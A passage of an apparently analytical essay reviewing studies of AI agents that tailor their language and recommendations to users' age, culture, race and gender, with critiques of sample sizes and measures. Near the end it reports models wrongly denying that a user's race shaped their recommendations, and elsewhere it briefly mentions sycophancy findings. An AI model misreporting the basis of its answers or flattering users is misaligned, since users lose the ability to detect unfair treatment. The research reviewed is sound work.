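Elderspeak combines several changes to speech, which may not all affect listeners in the same way. The case for limiting vocabulary is especially weak, because knowledge of words tends to hold steady or even grow with age. In the appointment experiment, the older participants scored 53.7 on a vocabulary test and the younger ones 42.1, so an agent that chose easier words for the older group would have been adapting in the wrong direction.

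Speaking speed is more reasonable to change. Vipperla and colleagues cite research showing that older people have more trouble with rapid speech, and with speech in noisy or echoing rooms. They also describe a test in which 22 younger and 22 older people used six commercial telephone services. The older users had particular difficulty with voices that spoke too fast, and they were more likely than the younger users to give up. This is a good reason to avoid fast speech, but not to speak more slowly than people normally do.

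Repetition may help some listeners, according to research cited in *Do the positive or negative attitudes younger adults have towards older adults* (Rogers, 2024), an undergraduate dissertation on elderspeak. The appointment system's confirmations also repeated information, but they did not improve recall. The two findings are compatible, since hearing a sentence twice may help someone follow it at the time without helping them remember it five minutes later.

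Rogers had seven young women do a communication task with a partner of their own age and with an older partner who was ageing normally. All seven used more sentence fragments, repetitions and questions with the older partner. Women with more negative attitudes to older people used more fragments, while those with more positive attitudes used more repetitions and questions. Seven speakers are too few to establish the link with attitudes, and the study did not measure how much the older partners understood. Still, the results suggest that a speaker can over-accommodate out of goodwill, which matters for agents because their designers usually mean well.

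Psychologists have worried about elderspeak partly because it may reinforce itself. In the communication predicament of ageing model, proposed in 1986, a speaker notices a sign of age such as white hair, expects the person to be less competent and speaks more simply. This makes a normal conversation harder, which can seem to confirm the expectation. A chatbot could repeat this cycle. If it explains what interest is to a retired accountant and she replies with an irritated "OK", it may take her short answer as a sign that she needs even simpler explanations.

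### Tone, liking and trust

Chin, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Like My Aunt Dorothy*, found some evidence that older users want less formal language, the reverse of what the designers of the 2017 restaurant bot assumed. They invited 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80 to a simulated home, where a voice assistant called RAVA guided each of them through games on a tablet. A hidden researcher operated RAVA from a script. Half the people in each age group heard a formal version, which referred to itself by name and said it was "pleased to make your acquaintance". The other half heard an informal version, which said "Hey there" and used "I". Both versions had the same voice and gave the same information.

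The assistant's formality had no detectable effect on how much people liked or trusted it, or how intelligent they thought it was. But older people were more willing to keep using the informal version, especially if they scored low on agreeableness, a personality trait that covers warmth and cooperation. Younger people were equally willing to use either. Older people also tended to compare the formal assistant to a librarian or a teacher, and the informal one to a friend or a relative, such as the aunt in the paper's title.

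This is one of the few results with the pattern that would justify adapting to age, but it is fragile. It depends on comparing 12 older people who heard one version with 12 who heard the other, and the finding about agreeableness depends on even smaller groups. The two versions also differed in more than formality. An assistant that talks about itself in the third person may simply sound odd, and a designer could fix that for everyone. When 145 other adults rated the recordings from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), the informal version averaged 3.99, almost exactly the midpoint. The study may therefore show only that some older people prefer a neutral assistant to a stiff one, and not that they want an informal one.

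Chin and colleagues mention earlier studies of formality with different results. In one, the 18 participants preferred a formal assistant. In another, people disclosed more sensitive information to a formal chatbot. Most of this work tested younger adults, sometimes in specific settings such as driving. The setting may explain as much of the disagreement as age does, because the same person may want brisk instructions in a car and a friendlier voice at home.

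Before researchers can test whether a style suits an age group, they have to produce one that people recognise. The Dialogue Modelling Group at the University of Amsterdam made a language model sound younger or older in two ways. One steered the model with a classifier trained to tell the two groups' speech apart. The other used lists of each group's most frequent words, excluding words that appeared on both lists. The researchers then showed 467 participants pairs of texts and asked which sounded more like an older or a younger speaker, collecting 9,000 judgements. Such judgements can show that people notice an adaptation, but not that they want it. A 72-year-old may recognise a text as typical of her generation and still prefer not to be addressed that way. Excluding the shared words also makes caricature more likely, since they are a large part of how people of any age talk.

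An agent that imitates a user's dialect raises the same difficulty more sharply. Listeners judge convergence partly by its motive, and a program that switches to African American English has no obvious claim to the dialect. Some users may find the switch friendly and others mocking. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) examines agents that use African American English or queer slang, and its questionnaire asks people whether they felt "a sense of sociability" when they talked to the agent. The answers measure social presence, the feeling of being with someone. How strongly a pupil feels this with a tutor that shares their dialect may not reflect how much they learn, so a school would also need to see test results.

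### Conversations based on personal information

Personalisation might do better than a style chosen for a whole age group. *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare* (Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running a conversation with a robot. The first followed a script, answering whatever the user said with a remark such as "I see" before asking its next question. The second used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The third used the same model with a profile of the user's gender, age range, education, work, three interests and personality test results. Eighteen people with an average age of 22 and eighteen with an average age of 76 talked to each version for about five minutes, in random order, and filled in a questionnaire after each conversation.

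The profile steered the conversations towards the users' own interests. But neither age group gave the personalised version reliably better ratings than the other two on any of 11 measures, including trust, enjoyment, usefulness and willingness to use the robot. The age groups differed slightly overall in how they responded to the three versions. On average, younger people found the scripted robot less sociable, adaptive and useful than the other two, while older people did not. None of the differences between individual versions remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 33 comparisons.

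Older people thus gave similar ratings to a robot that used their life history and one that took no account of what they said. The speech technology may have hidden some real differences. On average, the scripted robot took 9.7 seconds to reply, the one with the plain language model 12.6 seconds and the personalised one 13.2 seconds. Eight of the 18 older people also said the robot's speech was sometimes hard to understand. Slower replies may have cancelled out an advantage of the language model over the script, but they are less likely to explain why the two language model versions got similar ratings, since their average delays differed by only 0.6 seconds.

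A better explanation is that the conversation had no purpose beyond entertainment, so the robot could do little with the profile except pick a subject, which the user could have done in a sentence. An investment adviser that knew about the granddaughter's university fees could give different and better advice. Pozzi and colleagues also think five minutes was too short for people to notice the difference. In later interviews, some participants said they could tell the scripted robot from the others, but their ratings had not reflected this.

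### Robots that adapt to culture

CARESSES, a project to develop culturally competent robots for older people, ran one of the few experiments that lasted longer than a few hours and measured health. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned residents of nine care homes in England and Japan to three groups. One group got a Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with the full cultural software, another got a Pepper with a limited version, and the third got usual care without a robot. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could chat, listen to music, watch videos, play games or call their families.

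The fully adapted robot was told whether the resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese, and began with greetings and topics from a database for that culture. For English residents, the topics included football, Hollywood films and the Second World War. When it learned that a resident liked one thing, it guessed that they would like related things. The limited robot had no information about the resident's culture and largely guessed, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week both robots adjusted to what each resident had said. Comparing them therefore comes close to testing whether an agent that adapts to individuals benefits from starting with information about their group.

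| Average score, before → after | Adapted robot (12 people) | Limited robot (11) | No robot (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Freedom from emotional problems that limit daily activities (0–100, higher is better) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
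| Perceived cultural competence of the robot, after one week → after two (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | not measured |

Emotional wellbeing changed significantly more favourably with the adapted robot than with no robot (p = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a hundred trials). The average rose by 6 points in the adapted group, but most of the gap came from a 15-point drop among the people without a robot. Their scores also became much more spread out, which suggests that a few of them had a very bad fortnight. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. They also tested 12 outcomes in this comparison. If those outcomes were independent and the robot had no effect, there would be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

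The trial found no significant advantage for the culturally adapted robot over the limited one. Only this comparison can show whether the adaptation helped, because residents in usual care had no robot and so also missed the music, the games and the company. The difference between the two robots came closest to significance on emotional problems that limit daily activities (p = 0.066), where scores fell sharply in the group with the limited robot. For overall mental health, the paper's text gives p = 0.065 for the comparison between the robots, but its table lists that result under the comparison with usual care. Loneliness improved slightly more in the group with the limited robot.

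Residents also saw little difference in the robots' cultural competence. The adapted robot scored about one point more out of 28 at both stages, and the limited robot's total rose slightly more between the first week and the second. The limited robot might have been expected to do much worse, since it opened with sumo wrestling. Residents may have forgiven its bad guesses, or cared more about whether it remembered their answers. A robot that simply asked people what they liked might have done as well as either, but the trial did not include one.

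The University of Bedfordshire's press release *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* reported a "significant improvement" in the mental health of residents who used the culturally competent robot. But in the paper, the rise in those residents' wellbeing scores was not significant, and only the comparison with people who had no robot was significant.

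Knowing that a resident is English and old gives the robot little indication of how they will feel about discussing the war. The residents in the 2019 trial were between 65 and 98 years old. A 65-year-old was born nine years after the war ended, and the subject is no more personal to them than any other period of history. A 98-year-old was about 18 when it began and may have lost friends or a brother in it, so the subject could be painful.

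Mansouri and Taylor (2023), in *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?*, criticize most robotics researchers for equating culture with nationality. This makes the engineering easier, because a designer can look up what Germans or Japanese people eat for breakfast and program the robot to match. But it leaves out immigrants, refugees, religious minorities and anyone who does not live the way people in their country are assumed to. Many designers also rely on a framework that Geert Hofstede developed for international business, which describes each country by its average on six scales, such as individualism. Critics say this encourages stereotypes by ignoring differences between people within a country.

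Part of this criticism applies to CARESSES, which Mansouri and Taylor cite as an example of roboticists' growing interest in culture. Fifteen of the 33 residents who completed the trial identified as Indian and lived in English care homes. A single database for "Indian" culture would miss whatever they had picked up in England and differences in region, language and religion. However, the residents chose their own cultural label, and the robot stated its guesses aloud, so a resident who disliked football could say so and the robot would try another sport. Mansouri and Taylor do not want designers to give up on culture. They argue that the word has several useful meanings and that the right one depends on what the robot is for.

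### What small samples and short sessions cannot show

A result that is not significant in a small study leaves open whether the adaptation failed or the study missed its effect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The effect size d is the difference between groups measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals vary. With 12 people per group, as in the CARESSES trial or the older half of the RAVA study, d has to be about 1.15 to be detected reliably, which is a very large effect. In CARESSES, emotional wellbeing improved by 5.6 points more with the adapted robot than with the limited one. Scores among people with a robot had a standard deviation of about 17 points at the start, so d was about 0.33. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 150 people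 per group, or somewhat fewer if the analysis allowed for each person's starting score. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of this size, and the 5.6-point difference could as easily have arisen by chance.

Finding out whether two age groups need different treatment is harder still, because researchers have to compare the effects in the two groups. That takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect in everyone together. A study like that of Chin and colleagues, which had 58 participants, would need about 500 to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between older and younger people's responses to a style.

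In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults a storyboard instead of having them use an agent. In it, a man's voice assistant reminded him of routine tasks or warned him of emergencies, and explained why. Participants rated the explanations more highly when the assistant spoke in an agreeable way. In emergencies, explanations were especially effective when they cited what was happening in the home at that moment. These results are useful evidence about how to write an alert, and they suggest adapting to the situation. They don't support adapting to age, because the study had no younger participants, who might have had the same preferences.

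People's first impressions of an agent may also be a poor guide to how they will feel about it after longer use. Mathur and colleagues cite a study in which older adults' preferences among assistant personalities differed between short laboratory sessions and longer use at home. Chin and colleagues describe research in which people thought their voice assistants less intelligent the longer they used them. They also describe a study in which older adults began by using their devices for alarms and weather forecasts but over 16 weeks came to treat them more as companions.

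The people in these studies also differ from those whom adaptation is most likely to affect. The older volunteers in the experiment by Pozzi and colleagues probably already liked technology, and all but one of the participants in the RAVA study were white. *The CARESSES study protocol* set a target of 45 residents, 15 from each culture, but only three Japanese residents took part. The trial also excluded people with serious memory problems, who may be the most likely to benefit from simpler speech and the least able to correct a robot's wrong guesses.

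## What users want and what deployed chatbots do

Researchers built most of the agents in those trials themselves, so the results show little about what ChatGPT or Gemini does for everyday users. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. In April and May 2025 the team surveyed 1,200 Americans about which tasks they would want a chatbot to personalise. The team also had 800 Americans put set questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and send back the answers. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the participants in both studies.

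The survey defined personalisation as automatic customisation that the user has not asked for in the prompt, based on information the chatbot has or has inferred. Its results therefore cover only unrequested adaptation, whether to a group or an individual.

### Which tasks people want adapted

Each respondent saw 20 of 60 questions that someone might ask a chatbot and ticked those for which they wanted a personalised answer. On average they ticked about two in five.

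| Question | Wanted a personalised answer |
|---|---|
| What to make for dinner | 65.7% |
| How to describe strengths and weaknesses in a job interview | 63.2% |
| Where to go on holiday alone | 62.4% |
| Which low-risk investments to consider | 47.8% |
| Which colleges are good for English literature | 33.5% |
| Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize | 30.9% |
| Code to calculate a factorial | 20.6% |

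People wanted personalisation more often for subjective questions (47.7%) than for objective ones (33.8%). Almost a third wanted it even for a trivia question with one right answer. Some may have wanted the explanation personalised, and others may have answered carelessly, so the lowest figures probably don't reflect much real demand. The overall figures may also be too high, because the researchers had ChatGPT write questions that might warrant personalisation by gender or race.

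For each question they ticked, respondents chose which of their characteristics the chatbot should consider. Black respondents wanted it to use their race for 16.7% of all questions, and White respondents for 11.1%. Women wanted it to use their gender for 23.0% of all questions, and men for 19.9%.

Respondents also rated two worries from 0 to 10.

| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
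|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White respondents | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Black respondents and women worried more about both, but women were only slightly more worried than men about generic answers. The wording may have affected this result, because just before asking about generic answers, the survey told people that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated, and Asian or White, and that standard answers might be aimed at those users. Age may also partly explain the racial difference, since 54% of Black respondents were under 35, compared with 33% of White respondents.

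These worries made little difference to whether people said they would turn on personalisation. In all four groups, more than half would turn on each of four kinds, including chatbot memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared concern about privacy may have outweighed the groups' different worries about stereotyping.

The chatbot's apparent race also mattered a little. Some respondents saw a chatbot called Kate with a White woman's face, and others saw one called Imani with a Black woman's face. Both Black and White respondents wanted more personalisation by race when the face did not match their race. They may have taken the face as a sign of whom the product was made for, and wanted the chatbot to correct for that.

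### What ChatGPT and Gemini recommended

In the second study, 400 people used ChatGPT and 400 used Gemini. They turned personalisation on and asked 13 questions, each in a new chat. Seven of these matched topics in the survey and asked for recommendations, usually five, of things such as films, haircuts or cuisines. The researchers scored how much the recommendations varied between users:

personalisation = 1 − average share of users who received each of the five most common recommendations

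If each of the five most common cuisines was recommended to 90% of users, the score would be 10%. On every topic except cuisines and dating apps, the score was higher than the percentage of survey respondents who wanted personalisation. Wang and colleagues conclude that chatbots mostly personalise more than people want, but the measure can't establish this. A language model often gives different answers to the same question, and there are far more films than cuisines to choose from, so film recommendations would vary even if the chatbot had no information about its users. To separate tailoring from chance, the researchers would have needed to ask the same question several times from each account.

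ChatGPT's dinner suggestions varied little. It suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one. Dinner was the subject on which most survey respondents wanted a personalised answer.

The researchers counted how often each group received each recommendation and measured the distance between the two groups' counts. They then shuffled people's group labels 10,000 times to see how large a distance chance would produce. Most of the 22 planned comparisons showed no significant difference by race or gender. Film recommendations hardly differed between men and women, although 37% of survey respondents wanted them to take gender into account.

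Haircuts were the clear exception, with both chatbots giving men and women different suggestions. Most people would probably welcome this, but it shows that the chatbots had some information about users' gender. Gemini also tended to suggest credit cards with slightly higher annual fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes to men than to women. These differences matter more than those in haircuts because US law restricts discrimination in credit and housing.

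Gemini and ChatGPT both adapted to location much more than to race. Excluding answers that named only chain restaurants, 81% of Gemini users and 59% of ChatGPT users said the suggested restaurants were near them.

ChatGPT's dating app recommendations show how variation can look like tailoring. It recommended an app aimed at queer people to 14 of 77 queer users, or 18%. It also recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom were queer men. At least 46 of those 60 were not queer, which is about 14% of the non-queer users. ChatGPT was therefore only slightly more likely, if at all, to recommend such apps to queer users than to others.

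### Real users and simulated ones

Most earlier research on chatbots and race used simulated users, whose identity the researcher writes into the prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated two of these methods on the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. One introduced the user by a name associated with a racial group, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller. The other, from Kantharuban and colleagues, added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black".

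With the second method, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every user labelled Black and to 6% of those labelled White. It recommended *Little Women* to all the women and none of the men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of the men and none of the women. Gemini chose the same films for the same groups. But when 400 real people, half of them Black, asked ChatGPT for films, only one got *Black Panther*.

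Part of the explanation is that a prompt with "keep in mind" includes an instruction to use the person's race, which few real users give when they ask for a film. ChatGPT may also have had very little information about many of the real users. Only 238 of the 400 had any saved memories, and those memories may not have mentioned race. The field study therefore shows the average result for a sample of users in 2025, not what happens to a Black user whose race ChatGPT has stored. Only 78 people shared their memories with the researchers, too few to examine this well. As chatbots store more about their users, real accounts may become more like the simulated ones.

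Other studies suggest that simulations can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports that a model can answer the same test question differently in different users' accounts, and differently again with no history. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* found that, for questions about benefits, age made a clear difference only if the user's own message stated it.

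### OpenAI's name-swapping audit

OpenAI had published a much larger audit in October 2024, the name-swapping study by Eloundou and colleagues. The researchers put each name in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions. This situation was common, since ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. They compared genders using 30 common American names, such as Ashley and Anthony. They also compared names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. They tested six models on 66 tasks, from writing a story to debugging code.

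GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which answer had gone to whom. When they had done so in earlier trials, it called almost any difference harmful, even after they swapped the labels. They then subtracted the stereotypes that ran the other way:

harm score = share of pairs showing a harmful stereotype − share showing it in reverse

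Suppose a chatbot suggests early childhood education projects to women half the time and to men 10% of the time, and engineering projects otherwise. A random pair of responses, one to a woman and one to a man, has a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of matching the stereotype and a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.1) of reversing it. If the judge rated all such pairs as stereotypes, the score would be the difference, 40%. If the name had no effect, the two shares would be equal and the score would be zero.

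The actual scores for gender were far lower. For GPT-4o mini, they averaged a fraction of 1% in every subject area, and OpenAI put the overall rate at about 0.1%. Requests for stories produced the most stereotypes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, did worst. In a separate test on 100,000 chats, answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

A low rate of stereotyping can still affect many people. If users sent a billion messages a day and ChatGPT had the user's name for 15% of them, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 150,000 stereotyped answers a day.

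The audit also found differences in style. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, it rated the answer for the female name as plainer in language 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Answers for male names were slightly more technical. But GPT-4o's ratings of style agreed only weakly with those of human raters, so these results are less reliable than the ones on harmful stereotypes.

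Post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, reduced harmful gender stereotypes to about a fifth of their earlier level across the tasks and models tested. Before post-training, GPT-4o mini's answer to the question "What is 44:4" was about a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. Afterwards, its answer to both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

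The results on race are weaker because GPT-4o was a poorer judge of racial stereotypes than of gender stereotypes. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at only 0.67 when comparing Black and White names and 0.34 when comparing Hispanic and White names. Models from two other companies were not substantially better judges.

People from different groups also write differently and ask about different things, and a test that changes only the name cannot detect how this affects the answers. In a small extension, Eloundou and colleagues replaced the name with a profile such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." These profiles produced less harmful stereotyping than names did, although stated identities produced extreme film recommendations in the simulations by Wang and colleagues. Stating an identity may therefore change an answer a lot without making it harmful, and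 the instruction to keep the identity in mind probably added to the effect.

### Audits of newer systems

The models in both studies are now old, and OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's default model. In August 2026, for example, new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

OpenAI still uses the name test. It ran the test on GPT-5.6 with more than 600 prompts that had produced unusually high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, according to the model's system card, a document describing its safety tests. This version compares only male and female names, so it cannot detect racial stereotypes.

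Researchers usually run tests like this through an API, the connection programmers use, and the chatbot on a website may behave differently. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface between March and May 2026. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

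Testing on the website instead of through the API could change which model looked less biased. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but worse on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API. The researchers had turned memory off, so stored information about users cannot explain these gaps. They could not confirm that the website and the API always ran exactly the same model, so model differences may explain part of the gaps.

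*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions in conversations with vulnerable people, found that when users stated a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed with women 19 percentage points more often than with men. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because some groups were small. Women and men may also have stated different beliefs. The name-swapping method would have ruled this out by keeping the message the same.

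### What users know about memory

People can't control what a chatbot stores if they don't know that it stores anything. In the field study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know about its saved memories. Even among users who had saved memories, 55% did not know. After looking at their memories, 23% wanted to remove something and another 36% thought they might. The memories that people shared included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children.

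Users could not reliably find out what information the chatbot had about them by asking it. When users had put their name in ChatGPT's custom instructions and asked "What is my name?", 39% of the time it replied that it did not know. When they had not given a name there, it produced one 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

Just after seeing their memories, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use the feature. By the end of the study, after asking all 13 questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. Among Gemini users, whose chatbot drew on their search history, the figure fell from 92% to 27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that experiencing personalisation changes people's minds far more than information about it does.

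The fall is striking, but the first question asked whether people would use the memory feature, while the second asked whether they wanted instructions for turning personalisation off. The second question's wording, including the possible answer "I already know how to turn it off and will do it myself", may have suggested that turning it off was the normal thing to do. The researchers had also told everyone to turn personalisation on for the study, so some people may have gone back to their usual setting. Since most of the chatbot's answers showed little sign of tailoring, others may have decided that the feature was useless rather than intrusive. Asking the same question before and after would measure the change better.

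A small payment was also enough to overcome some people's concern about privacy. When the researchers asked for a copy of users' memories, 21% of those who had any agreed. When they offered 40 cents, 44% did.

### Whether the double bind holds

Wang and colleagues borrow the idea of an oppressive double bind from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who uses it for choices in which every option makes a person contribute to their own oppression. A Black woman who turns personalisation on risks getting stereotyped answers, but if she turns it off, she risks getting answers better suited to a young, educated White man. A White man faces the same choice but risks less with either option.

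The evidence supports the first half of this argument less well than the second, because the answers real users received showed almost no racial stereotyping, while the food suggestions were plainly generic. But the researchers did not ask whether these suggestions suited people, and nearly everyone got the same ones, so the study does not show that Black users were served worse. Black users did worry more about both stereotyping and generic answers, and such worry can itself be harmful.

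The dilemma also depends on the survey's all-or-nothing choice: people could turn personalisation on or off, but the chatbot decided which of their characteristics to use. Someone who can ask for adaptation case by case can request Ethiopian recipes at dinner time and leave out her background when she asks about credit cards, so that she doesn't give the chatbot information it could use to treat her differently as a borrower.

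It is safer for a user to describe the answer she wants than to state her identity, but she has to know what to ask for. "Keep in mind that I am Black" gives the model little information about what she wants, and in the simulations it always recommended *Black Panther*. A request for recent comedies by Black directors is much more specific.

Memory can undo this advantage. If the request for Ethiopian recipes is saved, the chatbot may use it weeks later when she asks where to buy a house. Asking case by case works only if the chatbot forgets the request or uses it only for similar questions. People whom the standard answer does not fit still unfairly have to make the extra effort of asking, but that is a smaller problem than having only harmful options. Companies could reduce this unfairness by making standard answers less Western, as Wang and colleagues suggest, so that the majority would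 sometimes have to ask too.

It is unclear how many people would want to make such requests. When the survey invited respondents to write instructions for a chatbot, only 32 of the 1,200 wanted to control personalisation within each prompt, according to Wang, Beeghly and colleagues' *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper. Of these, 26 wanted it on unless they said otherwise, and six wanted it off unless they asked. But the survey had already defined personalisation as something the user does not ask for, which would have discouraged such answers.

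The instructions are also a poor guide to what people want in general. The survey had offered two sample instructions, one about food and one about work. The most common instruction, from 22% of respondents, was not to personalise anything to do with work, and 18% mentioned food. But in respondents' choices on individual questions, help with job interviews and CVs was among the things they most wanted personalised.

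Better controls might help people express such distinctions. In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), participants tried several ways of adjusting a chatbot to their preferences. One wanted personalisation "for certain things, but not others", with separate profiles for work and private life. Another could not tell how the chatbot interpreted the numbers on a slider. A version called Calibrate matched people's preferences best. Some participants were willing to put in extra effort at the start if the chatbot then saved the result.

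## When tailoring becomes stereotyping

In the field study of real accounts, ChatGPT and Gemini suggested different haircuts to men and women, which few people would mind. Gemini also tended to suggest cards with slightly higher fees to men than to women when asked about credit cards, which is harder to defend. Both adaptations rely on generalisations about gender, so a rule against generalising would prohibit both. Philosophers who write about stereotyping have looked for better ways to distinguish such cases.

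### What is wrong with stereotyping

Lawrence Blum holds that stereotypes are false or misleading generalisations that people cling to despite contrary evidence. Someone who thinks that older people cannot use computers will remember an uncle who forgot his password and dismiss an aunt who writes software as an exception. On this view, stereotyping makes members of a group seem more alike than they are. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* summarises a later work by Blum, in which a stereotype links a group with a feature and so lets people draw conclusions about individual members.

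Erin Beeghly, who co-wrote the paper on double binds, uses the word "stereotype" more broadly, so that a stereotype can be true and applying it can be harmless. Defining stereotyping as bad would make it harder to ask why some cases are bad.

A popular view is that stereotyping is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. Since nobody can talk to a stranger without assuming something about them, philosophers have proposed narrower versions of this duty. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics about their group. Benjamin Eidelson puts more weight on autonomy, arguing that we should take account of how someone has shaped their own life and not treat them as less able to make their own choices. An adviser who knows that a 75-year-old client ran an accountancy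 firm, and still explains to her what interest is, fails by both standards.

Beeghly argues that no version of this duty explains every case of wrongful stereotyping. A remark can also be wrong because it demeans someone or adds to a disadvantage their group already suffers.

Frederick Schauer defends generalisations, including some that are wrong about many individuals. Airlines have long had to retire their pilots at a fixed age, although some older pilots are still fit to fly. An airline may be unable to reliably identify those pilots, and its mistakes would endanger passengers. This argument is strong when evidence about individuals is hard to get and wrongly exempting someone is dangerous. It is much weaker for a chatbot choosing its words, because the chatbot can ask the user a question and quickly correct itself.

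An accurate generalisation can also mislead. Suppose that 30% of people aged 75 want financial terms explained in simpler language, compared with 15% of people aged 40. The older group is more likely to want simpler language, but a chatbot that simplified its answers for everyone aged 75 would be wrong about 70% of them, while one that never simplified would be wrong about 30%.

### Four questions about any adaptation

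These accounts, together with the case for adapting only on request, suggest four questions.

1. **Did the user ask for it?** A request shows how the user wants the agent to treat them, so the agent does not have to decide this on their behalf.
2. **Is the trait relevant to the task?** Age affects when most people will need their savings. It does not affect which answer to a chemistry question is correct.
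3. **Is there evidence about this person?** A user's own words, choices and circumstances should count for more than what is typical of their group.
4. **Can the user see it and undo it?** Blum's complaint about stereotypes is that they resist correction. A user can correct only the guesses that they notice.

A user's clear request is usually enough to justify tailoring, unless the result would harm someone. Without a request, the agent needs a relevant trait and some reason to think that the generalisation fits this user. If it has little evidence, a guess may still be acceptable when mistakes would do little harm and be easy to spot.

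| Adaptation | Asked for? | Trait relevant? | Evidence about this person? | Visible and reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a historically Black college to a Black applicant | Arguably, if the applicant mentions being Black in the request | For some applicants | Only the mention of race | Yes, if the agent gives its reason |
| Different haircuts for men and women | Usually not | Partly | Little, without a photo or description | Yes, immediately |
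| Different credit cards for men and women | No | No | None | No |
| Simpler wording for a 75-year-old | No | Barely | Her message is better evidence than her age | Only partly |

Historically Black colleges admit students of every race, and choosing one partly means choosing a community to study in. If an applicant mentions being Black, the agent has good reason to include such a college in its list of suggestions, but not to fill the list with them, because that would assume that race matters more to the applicant than their subject or grades. If an applicant has mentioned only volunteering in Black neighbourhoods, the agent could suggest universities with strong community programmes.

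When an agent suggests haircuts, gender is a stand-in for the length and style that someone wants. A man with shoulder-length hair who is shown five short styles can see the mistake and correct it in a sentence. But a list of men's haircuts may hurt a trans woman, so even here it is better to ask about hair than to guess gender from a name.

An accurate generalization about a group is not enough to justify tailoring, as credit card recommendations show. If men earn more on average, gender carries a little information about which annual fee a person can afford. But income, spending and debts matter far more, and the agent can ask about them. An agent that used gender instead would pass an existing inequality on to women who do not fit the average, and a woman would have to compare her results with a man's to discover that this had happened.

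The 75-year-old can see that an answer is simple, but she may not realise that her age is the reason, or that other people get more detail. Unless she says the terms confuse her, the agent can offer to explain any of them and let her choose.

### Race, names and unrequested changes

Kantharuban and colleagues tested how race affects advice by sending about 120,000 invented requests to seven models. The simulated users wanted to know which universities to consider or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated their race, some mentioned things associated with a racial group, some used features of a dialect, and some gave no clue. For each set of recommendations, the researchers calculated how many people in the recommended places shared the user's race:

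mean share = (1/n) × Σ (people of the user's race in place r ÷ all people in place r)

Here n is the number of places recommended. Stating a race changed the results most for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Associated interests had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little effect.

The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. Without any racial cue, GPT-4o recommended universities where an average of 9.4% of students were Black. For Black users, the share was 28.3% when the model later answered yes and 11.1% when it answered no. The "no" answers were therefore wrong on average, though the effect was small. The other models showed the same pattern for Black users. A language model has no record of what caused its earlier answer, so users can't reliably detect an adaptation by asking about it.

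Some models also adapted badly when a user's race was stated. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained over half. Users who wanted Llama to consider race would still have received a narrow list.

The models' reasons varied too. When users differed only in dialect, the models were more likely to mention subways and buses to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and driving to Asian users. They also mentioned agricultural programmes to users who said they were Black. This difference may not be pure stereotyping, since several historically Black universities began as agricultural colleges and still teach the subject.

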